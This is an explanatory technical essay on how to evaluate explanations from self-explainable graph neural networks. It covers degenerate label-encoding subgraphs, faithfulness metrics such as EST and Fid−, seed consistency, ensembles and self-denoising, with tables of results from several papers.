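There are usually far too many possible graphs G′ to test them all, so Azzolin and colleagues sample 50. They keep each node outside the explanation with probability one half, then do the same with the remaining edges. They reject the explanation if any of the 50 graphs changes the predicted label or leaves the model close to undecided.

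### What ordinary training produces

Azzolin and colleagues trained GSAT, DIR and SMGNN with their usual losses on four datasets: RBGV, MNISTsp (handwritten digits as graphs), Mutagenicity, and SST2P (short texts labelled by sentiment). Every SST2P graph contains one comma and one full stop as isolated nodes, so these nodes carry no information about the label.

The researchers did not train the models to give misleading explanations, but they did tune the settings to favour small ones. For example, they cut the share of nodes that DIR selects from 50% to 1% on RBGV and from 60% to 10% on SST2P. The table shows accuracy and the share of explanations that each test rejected, in percent.

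| Dataset and model | Accuracy | Rejected by EST | Rejected by Fid− | Rejected by RFid− |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RBGV, GSAT | 100.0 | 59.3 | 12.0 | 6.2 |
| RBGV, DIR | 98.0 | 70.2 | 27.7 | 30.3 |
| RBGV, SMGNN | 98.9 | 86.8 | 54.1 | 77.6 |
| MNISTsp, GSAT | 94.7 | 2.4 | 1.3 | 5.3 |
| MNISTsp, SMGNN | 86.8 | 99.5 | 68.9 | 95.5 |
| Mutagenicity, GSAT | 80.6 | 64.5 | 50.7 | 36.8 |
| Mutagenicity, SMGNN | 77.9 | 75.2 | 61.9 | 50.3 |
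| SST2P, GSAT | 84.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| SST2P, DIR | 82.5 | 49.5 | 37.8 | 14.4 |
| SST2P, SMGNN | 83.0 | 4.3 | 1.7 | 4.4 |

(The table omits DIR on MNISTsp and Mutagenicity, where its accuracy was only 20% and 54%.)

On RBGV, all three models were almost always right, yet EST rejected most of their explanations. In one SMGNN run, the selector selected the green and violet nodes for one label and nothing for the other. An empty selection is an even simpler signal than a single node, so the theorem has to exclude it. Of the nonempty explanations in that run, Fid− rejected none and EST rejected 99%. In one DIR run, the selector selected the violet node for one label and usually a single blue node for the other.

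In the RBGV run that Azzolin and colleagues illustrate, GSAT instead selected roughly one red node for "red" and one blue node for "blue". These colours matter to the task, but a single node can't show which colour is in the majority. A rejection by EST therefore means that the explanation left out something the output depends on, but it does not prove that the explanation is a meaningless code.

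The results on MNISTsp show that degenerate explanations are not inevitable. GSAT highlighted the digit along with some of the background, and EST rejected only 2.4% of GSAT's explanations. SMGNN highlighted the background but still classified 87% of the digits correctly. Its AUC for finding the digit was 43%, slightly worse than guessing.

SMGNN's 99.5% rejection rate on these digits warrants some caution. In some runs its scores were so low that no node passed the 0.5 cut-off, so the researchers rescaled the scores in each graph to run from 0 to 1. The highlighted background may therefore reflect small differences between scores that were all near zero.

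On Mutagenicity, GSAT and SMGNN tended to highlight single atoms, such as carbon, that carry little information about the label on their own. SMGNN sometimes gave the same explanation for both labels. Azzolin and colleagues acknowledge that these explanations are hard to judge by eye. GSAT's AUC of 99.6% on Mutag in Miao and colleagues' tests need not conflict with the EST result, because the AUC measured how well GSAT ranked the marked groups in mutagenic molecules, while EST tests whether the nodes above a cut-off are enough to determine the prediction.

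GSAT passed every test on SST2P because it scored almost every word close to 1. Its explanation was the whole text, which is certain to be sufficient but doesn't show which words mattered. SMGNN highlighted emotional words, and the tests rarely rejected it. In the DIR run that Azzolin and colleagues illustrate, the selector highlighted the comma and the full stop for one label and often chose words such as "the" for the other.

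So the same method can give useful explanations on one dataset and poor ones on another. Developers can't tell from a model's accuracy which has happened, and they currently have no reliable way to steer training towards useful explanations.

### How well the metrics detect known failures

A developer can also plant misleading subgraphs on purpose, usually with little effect on accuracy. Azzolin and colleagues compared the metrics on planted explanations, which they knew to be unfaithful. They then repeated the comparison on RBGV and MNISTsp with explanations designed to contain everything the model needs.

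The table shows the percentage of explanations that each metric rejected, as a range across GSAT, DIR and SMGNN. A good metric has high numbers in the first four columns and low numbers in the last. CF stands for counterfactual fidelity. A dash means the researchers could not apply the metric or did not report a result.

| Metric | RBGV | MNISTsp | Mutagenicity | SST2P | Sufficient explanations |
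|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fid− | 12–32 | 65–93 | 21–70 | 8–51 | 1–22 |
| Fid+ | 15–27 | 38–58 | 4–5 | 9–44 | – |
| RFid− | 0–11 | 99 | 70–75 | 4–14 | 0–15 |
| RFid+ | – | 61–75 | 61–65 | – | – |
| Suf | 0–3 | 99 | 99 | 7–14 | 35–93 |
| Nec | – | 44–55 | 53–57 | – | – |
| CF | 5–50 | 91–95 | 55–69 | 23–42 | 7–93 |
| EST | 48–49 | 100 | 94–97 | 49–62 | 1–7 |

Every older metric that the researchers could apply to all four datasets failed badly on at least one of them. Suf rejected nearly all unfaithful explanations on MNISTsp and Mutagenicity, but it also rejected many sufficient ones, so its high rejection rates are weak evidence that it can distinguish between the two. EST was the only metric that did reasonably well in every column, although it accepted about half of the unfaithful explanations on RBGV and SST2P.

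EST's sampling helps explain the result on RBGV. Random deletion removes red and blue nodes at the same rate, so it seldom overturns a clear majority. In the example with three red and two blue nodes, blue outnumbers red in 19% of random draws, so 50 draws will almost certainly include at least one with a blue majority. With 60 red and 40 blue nodes, the chance per draw falls to 1.8%, and 50 draws include a blue majority about 59% of the time. With 70 red and 30 blue, this happens in fewer than one in a thousand tests. A tester could expose the code immediately by deleting only red nodes.

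Testing more graphs helps somewhat. For GSAT on RBGV, it raised EST's rejection rate to about 65%, while the older metrics levelled off at about 17% or did not improve. Azzolin and colleagues suggest that better sampling could help further, since random draws increasingly repeat graphs already tested.

A pass from EST therefore means only that the tester found no counterexample. A rejection can also be wrong, because some of the altered graphs may be unlike anything in the training data. EST uses the largest change rather than the average, so one such graph is enough to reject a faithful explanation. Azzolin and colleagues accept this risk because they consider it worse to deceive a user with an unfaithful explanation. EST rarely rejected sufficient explanations on RBGV and MNISTsp, which is reassuring for those datasets, but deleting atoms from a molecule could cause more false rejections.

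EST also cannot detect irrelevant material in an explanation. An explanation that includes the whole graph always passes because there is nothing left to put back, as GSAT's explanations on SST2P showed. So an EST result is hard to interpret without knowing the explanation's size.

If a tester could try every graph G′, EST would accept all prime implicants and reject any minimal explanation that is not also a prime implicant. On tasks such as counting, the losses of GSAT and SMGNN reward minimal explanations that EST will reject.

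### Remedies from text and images

The remedy in *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* is a third network, which tries to predict the label from the complement. The selector incurs a penalty of

max(L_R − L_C + h, 0),

where L_R is the prediction loss on the selected words, L_C is the loss on the complement and h is a margin. The penalty disappears only if the complement is clearly less useful than the selection. On the beer descriptions, this lowered accuracy on the complement from 85.8% to 73.6%, while accuracy on the selected words fell only from 87.0% to 85.3%. In a separate test on full reviews, the share of selected words that matched human annotations rose from 68% to 86%.

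On RBGV, this penalty would stop the selector from choosing the green node, because the complement would still contain every red and blue node. But the selector could avoid the penalty by choosing one of the three red nodes, which leaves two red and two blue. If it always left a tie, the third network could learn nothing from the complement. The single red node would still fail EST, because it is an incomplete explanation, though not a meaningless one like the green node.

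Azzolin and colleagues add that the penalty encourages the selector to include anything that correlates with the label, such as a misleading base. They also note that DIR, which has a separate classifier for the complement, still gave degenerate explanations.

Jethani and colleagues instead stop the predictor from learning the code. Their test, EVAL-X, trains a new model to predict the label from random halves of the input, then gives it the selected features. Because this model never trained on the selector's choices, it could not learn to infer the label from the position of the selected pixel. On L2X's single pixels, its accuracy was 11.4%, about chance for ten digits. Retraining a model on the selected pixels would not expose the problem, because the new model could learn the code too.

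The REAL-X method uses the same kind of predictor while training the selector. On the digits, it reached 93.8% accuracy, and EVAL-X still got 86.7% right from the pixels REAL-X selected. Two radiologists ranked the explanations of four methods for 50 chest X-rays. REAL-X's average rank was 1.08, while the other three averaged between 2.29 and 3.57.

These methods are harder to use on graphs. Azzolin and colleagues point out that deleting random nodes can reverse a red majority while the training label stays "red", which gives the predictor contradictory examples. This may not make the methods unusable, because a predictor can still learn how likely each label is given the nodes it receives, and it would be uncertain if it received only a green node. But unlike a masked pixel in an image, a deleted node leaves no visible gap, so the predictor can't tell a small graph from a damaged one. Azzolin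 and colleagues also cite Hsia and colleagues (2024), who found that the approach can be made to accept degenerate explanations.

EVAL-X also measures something different from EST. Like the retraining in GInX-Eval, it tests whether features predict the label in the data, not whether the original model relied on them.

### Embeddings trained without labels

Azzolin and colleagues tested only classifiers, so we can only infer whether the same failure can occur with embeddings trained without labels. The same algebra applies if the embedding Z replaces the label. A selection S in one-to-one correspondence with Z maximises I(Z; S) − β I(G; S), whether or not the encoder uses the selected part of the graph.

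A complete code would be harder to build, however. Choosing between a green and a violet node distinguishes two labels, but distinguishing all 4,337 molecules in Mutagenicity would take at least 13 such choices. A partial code is more likely. If the embeddings form two clusters, for example, the node's color could signal which cluster a molecule belongs to.

The risk probably also depends on which network processes the selected subgraph. USIB trains an additional network alongside its selector, so the two could develop a code, as the two parts of L2X did. TAGE runs the original encoder on the subgraph without training it further. That encoder can't learn what a green node is supposed to mean, so the green node's embedding would match the original only by accident.

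A tester could apply EST to these explanations by using the distance between embeddings as d, but would first have to decide how large a distance to allow.

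## Does the model select the same subgraph when it is retrained or run again?

Developers can also test an explanation by training the model again and comparing the two selections for the same graph, or by giving a trained model its own selected subgraph and checking whether it selects the same edges. Neither check requires anyone to mark the correct edges. Researchers call agreement in either check consistency. *On the Consistency of GNN Explainability Methods* instead calls a post-hoc explainer consistent if its explanations barely change when a small change to the graph leaves the prediction the same.

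### Retraining with another seed

A number called the seed fixes the random initial weights and the other random choices made in training. Tai, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *Redundancy Undermines the Trustworthiness of Self-Interpretable GNNs*, found that self-explainable GNNs trained with different seeds give inconsistent explanations. They attribute this to redundancy, in which a weak limit on the subgraph's size or information allows edges irrelevant to the task to receive high scores.

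Suppose a graph in BA-2Motifs has a six-edge house and a base of 20 edges. The house is necessary in every training run, so its edges score high each time. If the penalty for extra edges is almost zero, seven base edges may also score high in one run and a different seven in the next. Drawings of the two selected subgraphs then look quite different, although both contain the house.

The group trained ten models per method, each with a different seed, on BA-2Motifs and three sets of molecules (3MR, Benzene and Mutagenicity). The methods were GSAT, SMGNN, CAL and GAT, an attention model with no limit on size. A follow-up, *Self-Consistency Improves the Trustworthiness of Self-Interpretable GNNs* (Tai, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), gives figures for the disagreement. According to a summary on the website Paper Notes, SMGNN's disagreement score was 10.4 on BA-2Motifs, 16.1 on Benzene and 12.7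 on Mutagenicity, and GSAT's scores were 4.6, 6.9 and 10.1. The summary calls the measure SHD, presumably structural Hamming distance, which counts the edges on which two explanations differ.

Networks trained from different seeds can also select different subgraphs because they rely on different cues. This is unlikely on BA-2Motifs, where the base graph is random and unrelated to the label, but it is harder to rule out on molecules.

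### Why a size penalty leaves extra edges

Strengthening the penalty may not remove the redundancy, which Tai and colleagues found difficult to eliminate. They summarise two reasons in their May 2026 paper. One is that graphs differ, so no single penalty suits them all. For example, SMGNN's penalty divides the total score by the number of edges, so an edge in a graph with 100 edges is penalised a tenth as much as an edge in a graph with 10. A penalty strong enough to clear the background from the large graph may remove edges that the prediction needs in the small one.

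The other reason is that developers usually choose the penalty's strength by validation accuracy. Extra edges seldom lower accuracy, but missing edges often do, so developers tend to choose a weak penalty.

### Averaging over an ensemble

The 2025 remedy, an explanation ensemble, averages the edge scores of several independently trained models. If five models each give a house edge 0.95, the average is 0.95. If one model gives a base edge 0.9 and the other four give it 0.2, the average is 0.34.

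In the figures from Paper Notes, the ensemble roughly halved SMGNN's disagreement on all three datasets, to 5.0, 8.6 and 6.2. We would expect a similar drop if the extra edges were independent noise, because averaging five independent values shrinks the typical difference to 45% of its original size. On Benzene, the AUC for the annotated edges also rose, from 84.4% to 91.4%.

Averaging can't remove an error that all the models share. If every model scores a tree-shaped base highly because it usually accompanies the house, the tree will score highly in the average too. The averaged scores may help a chemist find the relevant part of a molecule, but they don't explain a prediction that one of the five models made.

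### Running a model on its own explanation

The other check needs only one trained model. The selector scores the edges of a graph, which gives a mask M₁. The tester weights the edges by these scores, runs the same model on the result and obtains a new mask, M₂. The self-consistency measure is the distance between the masks,

ESC = d(M₁, M₂),

for which d can be the mean absolute difference. If one edge goes from 0.80 to 0.50 and another from 0.70 to 0.68, the measure is (0.30 + 0.02) / 2 = 0.16. Despite the name, a lower value means more consistency.

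All four methods failed to reproduce their own edge scores on BA-2Motifs. The scores changed mainly on some of the base edges and stayed nearly the same on the motif edges. This resembles the pattern of redundancy, so Tai and colleagues trained for consistency, hoping to remove the extra edges as well.

Their method first trains a model in the usual way, then freezes the encoder and fine-tunes the selector and classifier with the usual loss plus a multiple of |M₁ − M₂|. For SMGNN on BA-2Motifs, Paper Notes reports that the distance between the masks fell from 16.9% to 1.8%. Results from different seeds also agreed more, as this table of disagreement scores shows.

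| Version | BA-2Motifs | Benzene | Mutagenicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| SMGNN | 10.4 | 16.1 | 12.7 |
| SMGNN, fine-tuned | 3.5 | 7.2 | 2.5 |
| SMGNN, fine-tuned and averaged | 1.5 | 4.1 | 1.4 |
| GSAT | 4.6 | 6.9 | 10.1 |
| GSAT, fine-tuned | 2.7 | 2.3 | 2.4 |
| GSAT, fine-tuned and averaged | 1.2 | 1.1 | 1.1 |

Fine-tuning reduced SMGNN's disagreement more than averaging alone did, and it did not require five models.

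The sigmoid function helps explain where the scores settle. Suppose we allow a difference of 0.05 between the passes. To reproduce a score of 0.5, the selector's output before the sigmoid must fall between −0.2 and 0.2, whereas any output above 2.9 reproduces a score of 1. Scores near 0 and 1 are therefore easier to repeat than scores in the middle. The classification loss keeps the necessary edges near 1, and the size penalty pushes the others down.

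*Combating Spurious Correlations in Graph Interpretability via Self-Reflection* (2026) also feeds explanations back into the model, but repeatedly, to refine them. This improved classification accuracy on Spurious-Motif, especially when the misleading link between motif and base was strong. The paper proves that optimal solutions are consistent from one round to the next, and uses this to design a fine-tuning step that further improves the AUC.

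### Why the scores move

The model's weights are the same in both passes, so the change must come from the input. Tai and colleagues point out that weighting the edges changes the messages between nodes, which changes the node vectors the selector uses to compute its scores.

In the toy version of ethanol, the oxygen's vector after two rounds was (3, 3, 2). If the mask gives the C–C and C–O bonds 0.1 each and the O–H bond 0.9, the vector on the second pass is (0.21, 1.82, 1.80). The first entry, which counts carbon, falls by 93%, while the last, which counts hydrogen, falls by 10%. A selector that scores the O–H bond mainly by the hydrogen entry will give it a similar score again, but the score may change a lot if it depends on the carbon entry.

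Tai and colleagues propose the latent-signal hypothesis to explain why only some edges' scores change. Under this hypothesis, some edges carry a stable signal that they matter, so a trained selector always scores them high, and others carry a stable signal that they don't, so it always scores them low. The rest have no signal of their own, so their scores depend on what surrounds them.

Tai and colleagues tested the hypothesis by comparing each edge's change in score with the average change of its neighbours. For SMGNN on BA-2Motifs with a weak size penalty, the two changes were more strongly correlated for base edges than for motif edges, as the hypothesis predicts. The correlation was only moderate even for base edges, which they take as a sign that some base edges carry a stable low signal. A moderate correlation is weak evidence for that. Neighbouring edges also share a node, and therefore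 half of the selector's input, which would produce some correlation whether or not the three groups exist.

Accuracy stayed at about 95–97% under weaker penalties, but fell to about 93% at β = 0.5 and to 81% at β = 1. As the penalty increased, the scores of motif edges also became more dependent on their neighbours, and at β = 1 their correlation could exceed that of the base edges. Too strong a penalty therefore makes the scores of the necessary edges unstable as well. This fits the idea that the selector has a limited total score to distribute and, under a strong penalty, cannot give a stable high score to every edge the prediction needs.

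Tai and colleagues also express the idea as a formula. If K is the total score the penalty allows, the selector stays within it with probability at least q provided that

K ≥ n₊μ₊ + n₋μ₋ + n₀ [ μ₀ + ½ √(q / (1 − q)) ],

where n is the number of edges and μ their average score, for edges with a high signal (+), a low signal (−) and no signal (0). The formula supports the hypothesis less than it may seem to. At q = 0.8 the square-root term adds a full 1 for every edge without a signal, and no edge can score more than 1, so the condition just reserves the maximum. The formula also takes the three groups as given and does not show that training produces them.

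Tai and colleagues acknowledge that they infer the groups from how edges behave and can't identify them in the model's weights. They describe the hypothesis as an explanatory framework, not a causal proof. The effect of masking on the node vectors is better supported because it follows directly from how message passing works.

### Discounting the edges that move

If unstable scores are mostly noise, a developer can reduce them without retraining the model. Self-denoising, the correction that Tai and colleagues propose, replaces an edge's score m₁ with

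max(0, (1 − η |m₁ − m₂|) m₁),

where m₂ is its score on the second pass and η sets the strength of the correction. Take an unimportant edge that scores 0.80 and then 0.50, and an important one that scores 0.70 and then 0.68. At η = 1 they become

- 0.80 × (1 − 0.30) = 0.56 for the unimportant edge;
- 0.70 × (1 − 0.02) = 0.686 for the important edge.

The important edge now ranks higher. Any η above 0.44 reverses the order of these two edges. But an unimportant edge that scored 0.80 both times would keep its score and stay at the top. An important edge whose score rose from 0.60 to 0.90 would drop to 0.42, because the formula lowers the score for changes in either direction.

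The table gives the AUC, in percent, for the annotated edges, with GIN as the network. "Corrected" means self-denoising, and "fine-tuned" means the consistency training described above.

| Model | Benzene, original | Benzene, corrected | Benzene, fine-tuned | Mutagenicity, original | Mutagenicity, corrected | Mutagenicity, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAT | 83.5 | 87.4 | 85.1 | 91.7 | 93.1 | 81.8 |
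| CAL | 77.6 | 79.1 | 88.7 | 96.4 | 96.9 | 96.5 |
| SMGNN | 84.4 | 88.1 | 90.1 | 98.1 | 98.5 | 98.3 |
| GSAT | 90.7 | 92.2 | 92.8 | 99.0 | 99.1 | 99.4 |

With GIN, self-denoising raised the AUC in all 16 combinations of method and dataset, by up to 3.9 points. The gains were small where the AUC was already close to 100%. With two other networks, GraphSAGE and GatedGCN, self-denoising very slightly lowered GSAT's AUC on BA-2Motifs.

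The correction adds 4–6% to the running time, while an ensemble of five models adds about 400%. Applying the correction before averaging worked better than averaging alone, so the two methods seem to remove partly different errors.

The results for faithfulness were mixed. Self-denoising lowered Fid−, here the share of graphs whose predicted label changes, from 2.1% to 1.1% for SMGNN on Benzene but raised it from 0.4% to 1.2% for GAT on Mutagenicity. With GraphSAGE, it raised CAL's Fid− on Benzene from 6% to 15%. Tai and colleagues attribute the increases to the unfamiliar edge weights and, for CAL, to its final classifier also receiving the complement. They consider Fid− a poor test of their method because an explanation with extra edges can easily score well. They rely mainly on the AUC, so the evidence for self-denoising is mostly about plausibility.

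They also derive that, when edges are kept or dropped at random, the correction can shift a prediction by at most η times the sum of m₁ |m₁ − m₂| over all edges. For 25 edges that score 0.5 and change by 0.1, this limit is 1.25 at η = 1, which is too loose to be useful because a probability can't change by more than 1. In practice, accuracy changed little, and it rose in all 16 cases after ten more rounds of training only the classifier.

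Tai and colleagues choose η by the accuracy of this retrained classifier, and suggest 0.5 or 1 as a default. Developers may miss redundant edges if they rely on accuracy, as they did when they used it to set the size penalty. But accuracy did fall when η was much too large, so developers can at least use it to tell when they are removing too much.

### From stability to faithfulness

An explanation can be faithful without being self-consistent, contrary to what Tai and colleagues state on the project page for the fine-tuning method. They call an explanation faithful if the model makes the same prediction from it as from the whole graph. Suppose a selector highlights both –OH groups in ethylene glycol on the first pass but only one on the second. If the model predicts "soluble" both times, the explanation is faithful but not self-consistent.

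The reverse does hold for a model of the form f(G) = g(e(G)). If the selector returns the same subgraph when it runs on its own selection, then e(e(G)) = e(G), and so

f(e(G)) = g(e(e(G))) = g(e(G)) = f(G).

Perfect self-consistency therefore guarantees sufficiency only in the weak sense, meaning a Fid− of zero. It does not guarantee that the explanation stays sufficient when a tester puts back other parts of the graph. For example, the selector that used a green node to signal a red majority can pick that node again when given it alone, but the explanation is still degenerate. A selector that relies on a tree-shaped base can likewise pick the same tree every time.

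The easiest way for a model to be consistent is to select every edge. If every edge scores 1, the masked graph is identical to the original, and the second pass must give the same scores. GAT did almost exactly this after fine-tuning on Mutagenicity. In Tai and colleagues' tables, its average edge score rose from 89% to 99.99% and its Fid− fell to 0.00%, while its AUC dropped by 10 points. Paper Notes reports a disagreement between seeds of 0.04. By these measures the explanation was almost perfectly stable, but it highlighted the whole molecule. Adding a size penalty, which in effect turns GAT into SMGNN, lowered the average score to 10% and raised the AUC to 98.3%.

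CAL's average score on Mutagenicity after fine-tuning was 50.03%, with a spread between runs of only 0.10 points, so nearly every edge probably scored about one half. The AUC, which depends only on how the scores are ranked, was still 96.5%.

Retraining could expose some explanations that self-consistency misses. If two runs both learned the green and violet code but with the colours swapped, a developer who compared them would notice the contradiction. Comparing runs would not expose a misleading base, because every run tends to select it in the same way.

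Instability is also only weak evidence against an explanation. Before any fine-tuning or correction, SMGNN's scores on BA-2Motifs changed noticeably on the second pass and differed between seeds, yet its AUC was 99.3%. The motif edges stayed at the top of the ranking, and most of the changes were among the edges below them.
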